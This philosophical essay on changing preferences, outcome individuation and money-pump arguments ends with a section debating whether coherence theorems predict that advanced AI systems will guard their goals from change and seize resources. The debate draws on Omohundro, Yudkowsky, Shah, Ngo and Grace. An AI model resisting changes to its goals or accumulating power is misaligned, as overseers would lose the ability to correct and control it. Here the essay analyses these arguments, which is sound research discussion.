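
In the drug example, we could recover a single ordering by counting "stop when bound" and "stop when free" as different outcomes. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) do the same in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes* for a consumer choosing between two assets. The liquid asset lets the consumer spend heavily in period 1 or wait until period 2. The illiquid asset pays out only in period 2. The consumer picks the illiquid asset, but would spend heavily in period 1 if given the liquid one.

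One explanation is that the consumer's preferences change. In period 0 the consumer wants low spending in period 1, with either asset, and in period 1 wants high spending. The other explanation is that the consumer has the same ranking in every period:

illiquid, low spending > liquid, high spending > liquid, low spending

On this second account, easy access to money is a temptation. A consumer with the liquid asset would find resisting so unpleasant that spending is the better option, so it is best not to have the choice. Gul and Pesendorfer point out that both accounts fit the same choices, but they prefer the second because it gives a clear answer about welfare. If preferences change, locking the money away helps the consumer by the standards of period 0 but harms them by the standards of period 1. If the ranking is fixed, it helps by the standards of both periods.

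That advantage makes the fixed ranking convenient for judging policies, but it doesn't show which account is true. It is also hard to describe a consumer as better off by their own standards if, in period 1, they resent having locked the money away.

The same paper shows how much we can learn from an agent's preferences at a single date, if we ask it to rank menus as well as outcomes. A menu is a set of options from which the agent will choose later. Before trying the drug, a sophisticated agent ranks the menus like this:

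{stop} > {stop, addiction} = {addiction}

The agent would pay to remove addiction from the menu, and it regards the full menu as no better than addiction alone, so we can infer that it expects to choose addiction from the full menu. Gul and Pesendorfer prove that a ranking of menus fits a generalised version of Strotz's model if and only if it is complete, transitive and satisfies a property they call No Compromise, which requires that merging two menus always produces a menu exactly as good as one of them.

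We cannot tell from an agent's ranking of menus at one date whether its expectations are right. A naive agent ranks {stop} and {stop, addiction} equally because it expects to stop, and so does an agent whose preferences will never change. We can tell them apart only by what they choose later. The test is whether the agent would have ranked the menu the same without the options it ends up not choosing. The naive agent fails because it later chooses addiction, but would have ranked the menu much lower without "stop".

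### Changes that the earlier ranking allows for

Preferences that depend on the past need not cause these problems. The person who wants an orange after a week of only apples can already agree on Monday that an orange would then be better than another apple. The addict, however, thinks before trying the drug that it would be better to stop after trying it, and disagrees afterward.

Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, turns this difference into an axiom. Suppose that, after consuming something today, an agent would like plan f at least as much as plan g tomorrow, whatever happens in the meantime. Then today it must like consuming that thing and following f at least as much as consuming it and following g. Together with several other conditions, this axiom guarantees a single system of utilities over full histories, in which the agent can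 value any plan by working backwards from its end, one step at a time.

The agent's tastes and its attitude to risk may both depend on what has happened so far. Haskell also works out how much of the past the agent needs to remember. Two pasts can share one memory state if they end in the same physical state, the agent is indifferent between them whatever plan follows, and they stay equivalent whenever the same step is added to both. The bored eater might only need to remember whether the week has included anything other than apples.

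Bowling and colleagues propose a related axiom in an appendix, which they call Sequential Consistency. Let C be a lottery over histories in which some partial history h may occur. Write C[h→A] for the same lottery with A as whatever follows h, and h·A for h followed by A. The axiom is that

h·A is better than h·B if and only if C[h→A] is better than C[h→B].

Under Sequential Consistency, the best way to continue after h is the same whether h is certain or only possible. This axiom follows from Independence. If h has probability p and D is everything that happens otherwise, then C[h→A] is a mixture of h·A, with probability p, and D, while C[h→B] is the same mixture with h·B in place of h·A. By Independence, D cannot affect which mixture is better. Bowling and colleagues think that people who doubt Independence would still find Sequential Consistency hard to reject.

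Some agents' changing preferences do not fit one ordering of histories. Imagine a gatherer that wants as much fruit as possible, as long as its risk of a fall is no more than 1%. A coin toss will decide whether it works today. If it has to work, it can gather 20 fruits by climbing a ladder, with a 2% risk of falling, or 10 from the ground with no risk. Before the toss, the total risk from planning to climb is 1%, so the gatherer plans to climb. If the toss then means it must work, the risk becomes 2%, and it stays on the ground.

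This gatherer abandons its plan although its way of ranking lotteries never changes, so a change of plan doesn't prove that an agent has reordered histories. Agent B does reorder histories, but without violating Sequential Consistency. On each day, its preferences maximise the expected value of a utility function, so they satisfy Independence and therefore Sequential Consistency, but the function is different on day 2. The axiom doesn't rule out this change because it applies to one set of preferences at a time, and Bowling and colleagues model the passage of time only as part of a history becoming certain.

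### Preferences about now

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit described a patient who wakes up in hospital and cannot remember whether a painful operation has already happened. The patient either had a ten-hour operation yesterday or will have a one-hour operation later today. Parfit expected most of us to hope for the ten-hour operation, because it would already be over.

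Suppose the patient wakes up on Tuesday morning and cares only about having as little pain as possible still to come. The hours of pain ahead depend on the date:

| | Ten hours on Monday | One hour on Tuesday afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Seen from Sunday | 10 | 1 |
| Seen from Tuesday morning | 0 | 1 |
| Seen from Wednesday | 0 | 0 |

On Sunday the patient prefers the one-hour operation, but on Tuesday morning prefers the ten-hour one, and by Wednesday is indifferent. The patient follows the same rule throughout, but that rule produces three different rankings of the same two histories. No single ordering of histories can capture the rule, because a history includes everything that ever happens but doesn't mark which moment is now.

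David Lewis discussed attitudes of this kind in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979). He imagined two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and the other on the coldest, but neither knows which of the two he is. They lack knowledge of their own place in the world. Lewis concluded that we should understand beliefs and desires as being about properties we might have ourselves, such as living on the coldest mountain or having already had an operation.

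We can write the patient's rule as a fixed function of a history h together with a time t:

u(h, t) = −(hours of pain in h after t)

Strotz's impatient person also has a rule of this kind, since the formula 1/(1 + days from now) never changes. The person whose weights follow the calendar has a fixed ordering of histories, but their reaction to a one-day delay changes over the years. So whether we call someone's preferences constant can depend on whether we describe them using calendar dates or time from now.

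If we let utility depend on the time as well as the history, though, we can describe every sequence of preferences as fixed. For agent B, we can define u(h, t) as the number of apples in h if t is day 1 and the number of pears in h if t is day 2. This puts agent B's two utility functions into one formula, but they still conflict. On day 1, agent B would still sign a contract for apples on both days, and on day 2 it would want to break the contract.

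Parfit's patient has no similar conflict to act on. Nothing the patient does on Tuesday can affect whether an operation took place on Monday, so no decision tree can include a choice between the two histories on Tuesday morning.

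## Does describing outcomes finely enough empty the axioms of rationality?

The sophisticated addict's choices fit one ordering only if "stop when bound" and "stop when free" are different outcomes. Philosophers call this fine individuation: counting two outcomes as different because of a small difference between them, such as what the agent turned down to get there. This is often reasonable, but someone who can split outcomes at will can explain away any inconsistency, so the axioms no longer rule out any pattern of choices.

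### Maurice's holiday

The economist Amartya Sen described a guest who takes a large apple rather than an orange, and an orange rather than a small apple. But between the two apples, the guest politely takes the small one, because the host will have whichever is left. The three choices go in a circle, which seems to violate Transitivity. Sen answered that we have described the outcomes badly. Taking a large apple is rude if it leaves the host a small one, but not if it leaves an orange.

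The philosopher John Broome wondered where this kind of answer would stop. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, discusses Broome's example of a traveller, Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering, home to Rome, and mountaineering to home. Maurice explains that if he stayed at home when he could have gone mountaineering, he would look like a coward. For him there are two ways of staying at home, and his ordering is:

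home, having turned down Rome > Rome > mountaineering > home, having turned down mountaineering

The circle has gone. Maurice's explanation is a reasonable one, but he didn't need it. He could have labelled every outcome with whatever he turned down:

| Choice | What Maurice takes | What he rejects |
|---|---|---|
| home or Rome | home, not Rome | Rome, not home |
| Rome or mountaineering | Rome, not mountaineering | mountaineering, not Rome |
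| mountaineering or home | mountaineering, not home | home, not mountaineering |

Transitivity applies only when the same outcome appears in two comparisons, and each of the six outcomes here appears in just one. If we give everything in the middle column a utility of 1 and everything in the last column 0, Maurice always picks the option with the higher utility. This method, a smaller version of the all-or-nothing function, works for any number of options and any pattern of choices between pairs.

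### Regret as part of the outcome

We can do the same to Independence. The best-known choices that violate it are the Allais choices, which involve four lotteries:

| | 1% chance | 10% chance | 89% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Lottery 2 | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Lottery 3 | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| Lottery 4 | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

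Many people prefer lottery 1 to lottery 2, and lottery 4 to lottery 3. Within each pair, the last column is the same for both lotteries, so by Independence that column should not affect the preference. Without it, lottery 1 is the same as lottery 3, and lottery 2 the same as lottery 4. Anyone who prefers 1 to 2 should therefore prefer 3 to 4.

But someone who picks lottery 2 and wins nothing has thrown away a certain million, and may regret it bitterly. Someone who picks lottery 4 and wins nothing would probably have won nothing with lottery 3 either. Suppose $1 million has a utility of 10, $5 million has 12, winning nothing has 0, and winning nothing after turning down a certain million has −20. The expected utilities are:

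- Lottery 1: 10
- Lottery 2: 0.89 × 10 + 0.10 × 12 + 0.01 × (−20) = 9.9
- Lottery 3: 0.11 × 10 = 1.1
- Lottery 4: 0.10 × 12 = 1.2

An expected utility maximiser with these utilities makes both popular choices. Again, the regret doesn't have to be real. If we label each prize with the lottery it came from, no two lotteries have a prize in common, so there is no shared part for Independence to cancel.

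### Broome's requirements of indifference

Broome used Maurice to attack a view that goes back to David Hume. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), he describes a Humean as someone who thinks that no preference is irrational on its own, not even preferring the destruction of the world to the scratching of a finger. A moderate Humean also thinks that some combinations of preferences are irrational, such as those that violate Transitivity, while an extreme Humean thinks that none are.

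If outcomes can be as fine as we like, Transitivity rules out nothing anyone might choose, which is a problem for moderate Humeans. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome suggested two ways to prevent this. We could count two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. If what Maurice turned down gives him no good reason for a preference, staying at home is a single outcome, and his choices are circular. Or we could let Maurice split outcomes freely, but require him to be indifferent between two outcomes if nothing about them justifies a preference. He would then have two ways of staying at home, but he would have to rank them equally, so his choices would still be circular.

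On both suggestions, some preferences are irrational on their own, which a Humean denies. Broome concluded that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean".

Mamou replies that decision theory was never meant to do what Broome asks of it. The axioms apply to a description of a choice, and whoever uses them assumes that the description includes everything the agent cares about. Maurice is irrational if "home", "Rome" and "mountaineering" include everything he cares about, but not if he also cares about looking like a coward. He can't claim that both descriptions are complete, and we can't use the axioms to determine which one is. Mamou would leave that to a separate theory of how to represent choices, which nobody has yet worked out. This reply preserves the axioms as a test of a given description, but until we have that theory, Maurice can always offer a description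 that passes the test.

We can't avoid the problem by giving "home" a single value, however finely we divide it. In Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, an option's value is the average of the values of the ways it might turn out, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose Maurice values staying at home without shame at 3, Rome at 2, mountaineering at 1, and staying at home in shame at 0. If he thinks the two ways of staying at home are equally likely, "home" is worth 1.5, which puts it between Rome and mountaineering, so his preferences don't form a circle. But when Maurice chooses, he knows what he is turning down, so "home" is worth either 3 or 0 to him. Mamou also concludes that Jeffrey's theory doesn't settle whether Maurice is rational.

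### Asking Maurice

James Dreier wants to defend the moderate Humean. In *Rational preference* (1996), he hopes to show that decision theory can serve as a theory of practical rationality, and he thinks it must play a very large part in any Humean account. As Mamou reports it, Dreier's answer to Broome is that whether Maurice's preferences are rational depends on what Maurice cares about. They are rational if he prefers mountaineering to staying home because of how refusing would look, but irrational if he hadn't noticed that his preferences were circular, or had noticed and didn't care.

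Suppose we ask Maurice whether he prefers "home, having turned down Rome" to mountaineering. His explanation commits him to saying yes. But nobody can give him this choice, because if he could go mountaineering, staying home would mean turning down mountaineering. So his choices can't prove that his preferences are intransitive. Transitivity still constrains him, but only through the distinctions he draws and how he ranks outcomes he could never choose between.

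Mamou objects that this question doesn't suit everyone who chooses as Maurice does. Mauricette makes the same three choices for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home, and she loves Rome even more. But if she goes to Rome when she could have stayed at home, she gets homesick. She would answer no to Dreier's question, since she prefers skiing to staying at home whatever the alternative was, yet she seems as rational as Maurice. Her preferences do fit one ordering:

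Rome, having turned down mountaineering > mountaineering > home > Rome, having turned down home

We could handle Mauricette by asking about all the labelled outcomes. With three destinations there are 6 labelled outcomes and 15 pairs, but the traveller could actually face only 3 of those pairs. With ten destinations there are 90 labelled outcomes and 4,005 pairs, of which the traveller could face 45. For the other pairs, we would have to rely on what the traveller told us, or find some other way to learn which distinctions they draw. Mamou finds it implausible that people should have to check so many impossible choices before they count as rational.

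### Paying to be left alone

In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson defends the axioms with money pumps. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with what it had at the start but less money. Gustafsson gives a version that works even on an agent that foresees the whole series.

Suppose Maurice has a free week at home, and a travel agent comes to the door. Maurice can pay a small fee to make the agent leave. If he refuses, the agent will offer him Rome instead of his week at home, and if he refuses that, the agent will offer him mountaineering. Maurice thinks ahead. He would accept the last offer, because he prefers mountaineering to staying at home. Refusing Rome would therefore lead to mountaineering, and he prefers Rome to mountaineering, so he would accept Rome. His first choice is then between Rome and a week at home minus the fee.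 He prefers the week at home, so he pays, although he could have stayed at home without paying by refusing all three offers.

Maurice could escape by splitting outcomes again. He might say he prefers home minus the fee to Rome, but prefers Rome to "home minus a fee that I didn't have to pay". Gustafsson replies that if we allow this without limit, any series of choices is compatible with rationality. *Money-Pump Arguments* traces the point to a 1955 paper by Donald Davidson and colleagues.

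Gustafsson's limit is to treat two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. This is close to Broome's first suggestion, but the two rules differ when outcomes are so unlike each other that rationality might forbid us to rank them at all, even as equals. Broome's rule would treat such outcomes as the same, since it isn't rational to prefer either, while Gustafsson's would treat them as different.

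Under this limit, Maurice is not allowed to care that the fee is avoidable. Given his preferences, he knows that if he doesn't pay the agent, he will end up in Rome. He has already lost the chance to spend the week at home without paying, so Gustafsson compares minding that loss to minding about money already spent. This is a reasonable view of sunk costs, but it is also a view about what is worth caring about, and an extreme Humean can reject it. Gustafsson acknowledges that it departs from a purely formal decision theory.

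The limit can let us offer choices that would otherwise be impossible. According to Gustafsson, Maurice may care about being a coward, but not about the bare fact that mountaineering was the alternative. The outcome that matters is then "home, without being a coward", and we can offer him that instead of mountaineering. If he only minds looking like a coward, for example, we could make sure nobody finds out what he turned down. If he then stays at home, his explanation holds up. If he still goes mountaineering, his preferences are circular, and the travel agent can exploit them to take his money.

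Gustafsson has a money pump for the Allais choices too. Someone who makes those choices gets lottery 3 if a coin lands heads and lottery 2 if it lands tails. After the toss, they would pay a fee to swap lottery 3 for lottery 4, or lottery 2 for lottery 1. But before the toss, swapping and not swapping give the same chances (50% for $1 million, 5% for $5 million and 45% for nothing), so the fee would not improve their odds. If they foresee the swap, they will pay a slightly smaller fee at the start to prevent it, although they could have kept the original gamble for free.

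This argument no longer works if regret is part of the outcome. Winning nothing in lottery 2 is then worse than winning nothing in lottery 4, so the two plans don't offer the same prizes. Regret is unpleasant, and avoiding it seems as rational as avoiding any other bad feeling. We could test this explanation by promising people that they will forget the choice before they learn what they won. Anyone who still makes the Allais choices must be moved by something other than the feeling of regret.

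### Does it matter what day it is?

Complete histories describe outcomes about as finely as possible, since each history includes the date of every event and every offer Maurice receives. So when we describe an agent's changing values as one fixed preference over histories, we rely on fine descriptions of outcomes from the start, and we can ask which differences between histories the agent has any reason to care about.

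Agent A, the fruit gatherer with one fixed utility function, values apples only on day 1 and pears only on day 2. There could be a good reason for this if, for example, an apple buyer visits on the first evening and a pear buyer on the second. The agent would then care about selling its fruit, and the date would matter only because it affects which fruit will sell. If there is no such reason, Broome's requirement would make the agent indifferent between "apples, pears" and "pears, apples", which differ only in their dates, but Agent A gives them utilities of 20 and 0.

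Agent B, whose values change overnight, passes this test. On both days it is indifferent to when it gathered its fruit, so it gives both mixed histories the same utility, 10. Redescribing agent B as agent A therefore replaces a change in values with a fixed preference that Broome might well call irrational.

A fixed function can fit what agent B did even if we require it to be indifferent to dates. A gatherer that wants the smaller of its two piles to be as large as possible also gives 10 to both mixed histories, and 0 to two days of the same fruit. "Apples, pears" is therefore one of its two best histories, even though it doesn't care about dates. We could tell that an agent does care about dates only if we saw it give something up just to gather the same fruit in a different order.

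### Indifference to Tuesdays

Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* describes a man who cares about his pains and pleasures in the usual way, except that he doesn't care about anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over moderate pain on Wednesday. Parfit called this irrational, and many philosophers agree.

If the man is just as indifferent when Tuesday arrives, his preference never changes. It has a simple utility function over histories:

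u(h) = −(amount of pain in h that does not fall on a Tuesday)

If he ranks lotteries by the expected value of this function, he satisfies all four axioms. He never regrets his plans, and no money pump based on those axioms works on him, so any fault in his preference must be something other than inconsistency.

Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* defends a man who doesn't care about future agony if it will fall on a Tuesday. According to Richard Chappell's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), her defence begins by distinguishing two versions of him. One is indifferent to Tuesdays only while they are in the future. When Tuesday begins, he starts to care about the agony he has arranged and tries to get out of it. His ranking of histories changes twice a week, so no fixed ordering fits it.

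The other version, whom Street calls Indy, remains indifferent on Tuesdays. Street asks us to imagine in detail how he lives. Perhaps because of some strange evolutionary history, he goes through a regular cycle, and on Tuesdays he feels detached from pain, as a Buddhist monk might from the heat of burning coals. He still feels the pain but doesn't suffer from it in the ordinary way. Scheduling his operations for Tuesdays then seems much less irrational.

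Chappell replies that Indy doesn't care about Tuesdays themselves. He cares about suffering, and he happens not to suffer on Tuesdays. In a dungeon with no calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that pain had stopped bothering him. To test someone's attitude to the date itself, we have to keep everything else the same. So Chappell offers Indy a choice between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday, if necessary after convincing him that it's Wednesday. If Indy picks the moderate suffering, he isn't indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, and if he picks the intense suffering, he no longer seems reasonable.

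The reply shows that Indy's case does not defend caring about dates themselves. Like the apple buyer's case and Maurice's fear of looking like a coward, Indy's detachment gives us something to care about other than the bare label. But Chappell relies on intuition when he says that true indifference to Tuesdays is irrational. A Humean could agree that the man who chooses agony on Tuesday is very strange and still see nothing irrational in his choice.

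### What a limit costs

The man who truly cares about Tuesdays shows a drawback of each kind of limit. Broome and Gustafsson can condemn his preference only by relying on a substantive view about what matters, and people disagree about that. Dreier's test is whether the agent really draws the distinction, and the man does, so he passes however odd his preference seems. Dreier's test avoids judging what he cares about, but its verdict depends on facts about his mind that his choices may never reveal.

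We could also take the axioms to be about which outcomes are better, rather than which ones the agent prefers. Equally good outcomes would then have to rank equally, whatever anyone felt about them. According to a review of José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality*, Bermúdez objects that such a theory can't guide action, because we can't use betterness in practical reasoning. The theory would also be of little use for judging whether an agent's values had changed, since an agent can start or stop wanting something without it getting any better or worse.

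The redescription can be true despite these limits. If the man has cared all his life about every day except Tuesday, that is his fixed preference, whether or not it is rational. But anyone who redescribes a change of values to show that the agent was rational all along has to explain why the dates should matter.

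## Do coherence arguments still say anything about how agents behave?

A coherence argument is an argument that an agent whose preferences break certain axioms will do worse by its own standards. Money pumps are the best-known kind. Some writers on AI safety have used these arguments to predict that advanced AI systems will behave like expected utility maximisers with stable goals. But if any behaviour fits some utility function over histories, it is hard to see how this prediction could be false, or what we could learn from it.

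### From wasted money to fixed goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in March 2008. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person will drive in circles, wasting time and energy. Competitors can profit from such preferences, so markets tend to remove them, and natural selection tends to remove weaknesses in other species. These pressures act only on weaknesses that a competitor is already exploiting, but an AI system that could inspect and rewrite itself would look for all its weaknesses and fix any that didn't take too many resources to fix.

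Omohundro concludes that such a system would end up behaving like an expected utility maximiser and would protect its utility function from change. For example, if someone gave a system that loved books the goal of burning them, it would then do very badly by its original standards.

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a similar case with fruit in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). A trader starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She swaps the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples and another for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she has lost 3 apples. Her first trade makes sense only if an orange is worth at least 4 apples, and her second only if it is worth at most 2. Yudkowsky calls her strategy "dominated", meaning that another strategy would have done strictly better, in this case making no trades.

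He notes that the argument assumes the trader wants more fruit and doesn't determine how much she should value an orange. It shows only that if she never wasted fruit, she would trade as if she had an exchange rate, not that she has one in mind.

The prediction about AI appears on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles that Yudkowsky wrote for. Its article *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* argues that strong and general optimisation should remove any wasteful behaviour that a human could easily predict. A powerful system might still break the axioms in ways too subtle for us to notice. Yudkowsky also allows that a system could be powerful without being optimised enough for the prediction to apply, for example by running a fixed set of algorithms on huge amounts of hardware.

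### The robot that only twitches

Shah's objection applies even to a robot that only twitches, with its motors driven by a fixed list of random numbers. Under Shah's utility function, which awards points for following a given policy, this robot is a perfect utility maximiser, yet nobody would describe it as pursuing a goal. So we can't conclude that a machine pursues a goal just from knowing that it maximises some utility function.

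A robot that wanted to twitch as much as possible would protect its power supply and might gather spare parts, and Shah agrees that a superintelligent version could be dangerous. The robot with the list does none of this. If it breaks down on day 3, we can say that it wanted to twitch for two days and then break down.

Shah was objecting to an argument he had often heard. It assumes that we will build superintelligent agents and that they will be rational. They will therefore satisfy the axioms, the argument goes, so we can treat them as expected utility maximisers, which will seize resources and kill us. Shah notes that the axioms contribute little to this argument. In a world without chance, where the AI could predict everything, the axioms would require little more than that its preferences don't go in a circle. It would be very surprising if that alone showed that an AI was dangerous.

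### Once around San Francisco Bay

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, tried to find a version of the claim that isn't empty. The standard axioms apply to the preferences an agent has at one moment, including preferences about choices it will never face. The prediction about AI, however, concerns what agents do over time. As Ngo explains in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), we can connect the two only if we decide what counts as an outcome.

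His first definition takes states as the outcomes, and an agent behaves coherently if we can give each state a fixed value such that the agent always picks the action with the highest expected total value from then on. His second definition takes whole trajectories, or histories, as the outcomes, and no series of choices can be incoherent under it.

Suppose a traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. A traveller who cares only about states has wasted $150, because they end up where they started, but one who cares about histories may have wanted the round trip. Yudkowsky treats loops like this as mistakes, so Ngo infers that he can't mean preferences over histories. But no coherence theorem requires an agent to care about states rather than histories.

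Defining preferences only over states of the world at a single time would also rule out some ordinary goals. An author might want at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. No snapshot of the world can show whether she succeeded, since the records might be lost or forged. A musician who wants to play a whole song won't be satisfied with playing only the last note and falsely believing they played the rest.

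The traveller also never returns to exactly the same state, because they are slightly older, perhaps sunburnt, and remember the trip. If such differences can matter, preferences over states can fit as much behaviour as preferences over histories. Ignoring them means relying on our own view of which differences are important, as Broome and Gustafsson do when they limit how finely Maurice may describe his holidays. Ngo would therefore rather stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and instead ask whether a system is goal-directed, which is openly a matter of judgement. He later noted that he was no longer sure his two definitions were useful, but that he stood by the broad argument.

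Ngo also points out that no coherence theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time. An agent's values might change through blackmail or brain damage, for example. He expects a very capable AI to keep its goals because it would want to protect them, not because the axioms forbid a change.

### Two coins for a pear

We can test this by running a money pump across a change in values. An agent has a pear. On day 1, a trader offers it an apple in exchange for the pear and one coin. On day 2, the trader offers the pear back in exchange for the apple and another coin. The agent accepts both offers, so it has its pear again and is two coins poorer.

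Two quite different agents might do this. One plans to eat the fruit on the evening of day 2, and its values change overnight. On day 1 it would pay up to 3 coins to eat an apple rather than a pear, and on day 2 it would pay up to 3 coins for the opposite. The other agent is a painter with a fixed, time-indexed preference. It wants an apple to paint on day 1 and a pear to paint on day 2, and each is worth 3 coins to it. Counted in coins, the possible histories are worth:

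| | Painter, both days | Changed agent, on day 1 | Changed agent, on day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep the pear | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| swap, then keep the apple | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| swap, then swap back | 4 | −2 | 1 |

The painter gets its best history, because it pays 2 coins for a day with an apple, which is worth 3 coins to it. The changed agent has lost 2 coins for nothing, because on both days it judges what happened to be 2 coins worse than keeping the pear.

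Yet neither choice was a mistake by the agent's values at the time. On day 1 it expected to keep the apple, which was worth 2 to it rather than 0. On day 2 the first coin was already gone, and swapping back raised the value from −1 to 1. The loss comes from the conflict between its preferences on the two days, which the axioms don't cover.

An agent can take a loss like this without being irrational. Someone who discovered overnight that they were allergic to apples would also pay twice, and we wouldn't blame their preferences. The pump also fails against a sophisticated agent, which sees the change coming. On day 1 it would realise that it was going to swap back, compare −2 with 0, and keep the pear.

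Many changes of values waste no resources. Agent B, the gatherer that wants apples on day 1 and pears on day 2, ends up with ten of each. On each day it would have preferred some other history, but no history is better by the preferences of both days, because its apples and pears add up to 20 whatever it does. An agent wastes resources only when it spends them to undo something it spent resources on earlier. A coherence argument might show that capable agents will avoid this, but they could avoid it through foresight, without keeping the same values.

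### Why should goals stay fixed?

In 2022, nostalgebraist asked why a capable AI should have a fixed goal, partly because humans don't seem to need one. Our ability to reason and plan serves many aims, and we became far more capable than other apes while our goals kept changing. An agent with a fixed goal may want to protect it, but that doesn't explain how the agent came to have one.

Rob Bensinger, who also writes about AI risk, answered that goals could start out unstable and become stable later. An agent that keeps changing its goals is like a group of agents fighting over the same resources. Bensinger imagines a woman who turns into a werewolf at every full moon. If she keeps turning a switch on and the werewolf keeps turning it off, both waste their efforts. She might chain up the werewolf or find a cure, or the two might agree to become a single agent that pursues a compromise. Both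 would prefer some stable goal to endless struggle, though they would disagree about which goal.

This account describes well what the changed agent in the money pump would want if it understood its situation. It applies less well to agents whose earlier and later selves don't compete. An agent that cares each day only about what it eats that day has no reason on Monday to interfere with Tuesday's lunch. Someone who wants their future self to have whatever it likes at the time has no reason to interfere either.

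Some agents might also value being able to change. In a related discussion, one participant said they would refuse a pill that turned them into a maximiser of one simple utility function, and argued that agents with changeable values wouldn't choose to give those values up. Another replied that such agents could leave themselves as they are and still build machines with fixed goals. That seems right, but those machines would exist because someone chose to build them, not because changing values are incoherent.

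### Which choices would show a conflict?

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, accepts that the axioms don't imply goal-directed behaviour, but doesn't think Yudkowsky claimed they did. She takes him to argue that if an agent is goal-directed, an expected utility maximiser is the right model of it. She expects the most important systems to be goal-directed, because defending the world against dangerous AI would require sophisticated long-term plans, and she regards the ability to make such plans as goal-directed almost by definition.

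Shah answered that Google Maps plans routes without trying to gain resources or power. Kosoy replied that Google Maps works within a map that someone else supplied. A general system would have to build its own model of the world, and any good model would show that resources are useful for almost any goal. But a system could know that resources are useful without wanting them. For example, it could work out that a plan needs more fuel without caring whether anyone carries out the plan.

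John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, defended coherence theorems in a discussion with Shah under Yudkowsky's essay. He called it "wildly misleading" to say that we can explain all behaviour as expected utility maximisation. In his view, we first have to specify what counts as a resource and an outcome, and we can then use coherence theorems to work out how an agent that wastes no resources would behave. For example, an *E. coli* bacterium has limited energy to search for food, so Wentworth expects the theorems to yield real predictions about how it swims. If those predictions turned out false, we would learn something about the bacterium or the selection pressures that shaped it.

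Shah agreed that the theorems have content in cases like this, where the resources and outcomes are often obvious. He objected only to the abstract argument, in which all we know about an AI is that it is intelligent.

Wentworth also said that it is harder to use preferences over histories to explain a system's behaviour if we know what the system would do in situations that never arise. Shah agreed that the claim is then no longer empty, but asked how anyone could know this about an AI that doesn't exist yet.

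Shah may have conceded too much here, since the all-or-nothing function also covers situations that never arise. Knowing what the agent would do in those situations helps only if we also limit which outcomes can count as different.

Suppose we assume a gatherer cares only about the fruit and coins it has at the end of the day, and always prefers more coins. In the north orchard, it would pay a coin to swap ten pears for ten apples. In the south orchard, it would pay a coin to swap ten apples for ten pears. It visits only one orchard, so we never see it make both choices. But no utility function over final holdings fits both, since it would have to rank the apples above the pears by more than a coin, and the pears above the apples by more than a coin. If the function can also depend on which orchard the gatherer visited, it can fit both choices.

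*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), by Wentworth and David Lorell, relies on such a limit. The agent in their theorem cares only about the final state and gets no reward along the way. They call this restriction "load-bearing", which makes sense because it rules out rewards like Shah's points. They also note that their proof no longer works if the agent is unsure which state it is in.

### A force towards coherence

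Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, thinks that Shah's objection requires too much of coherence arguments. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), she argues that coherence could make some kinds of behaviour more likely without making any kind impossible. She also argues that whether an agent is coherent depends on its actual preferences, not on whether an observer can find a utility function that fits its behaviour.

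In one of her examples, an assistant program buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The owner now pays $6 a week and can't go to the classes. Perhaps the program wanted exactly this series of purchases. But suppose it only wants its owner to have a good membership and to save money, and it weighs these two aims differently each time. Then it is wasting money it wants to save, which gives it a reason to change.

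Grace compares this to two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second couple is more likely to drive off eventually.

She expects that an agent that removes its inconsistencies will usually end up with values close to the ones it started with. For example, a creature that treats a red ball as worth anything from ten to fifteen blue balls is more likely to settle on twelve than to start caring about one particular sequence of trades. The more consistent agent will also waste less, so it will pursue its aims more effectively. Similarly, a company that replaces its chief executive every few months with someone who has different priorities gets less done than one that keeps to a single plan.

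The argument applies differently depending on whether we describe an agent as having one fixed preference or changing values. Grace considers a creature that values each red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days. She accepts that if this is a fixed preference, the creature faces no obvious pressure from within to change it. An agent whose values switch back and forth does face such pressure if it can see that it keeps undoing its own work. So even if both descriptions fit everything the agent has done so far, they may lead us to expect different behavior in future.

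Other people could still put pressure on the Tuesday creature to change. If you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, and your AI then buys you one for $15 because it's Tuesday, you and the AI together have spent $2 more than you needed to. You would have a reason to change the AI, even though nothing is wrong with its preferences by its own standards.

Grace doesn't claim to know how strong this force is. Humans still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years. One commenter suggested that an agent might learn a simple trick for avoiding a particular money pump without changing the rest of its preferences. This is quite plausible, since the agent with the pear could protect its coins with a rule against buying back anything it has just sold, and its values would still change as much as before.

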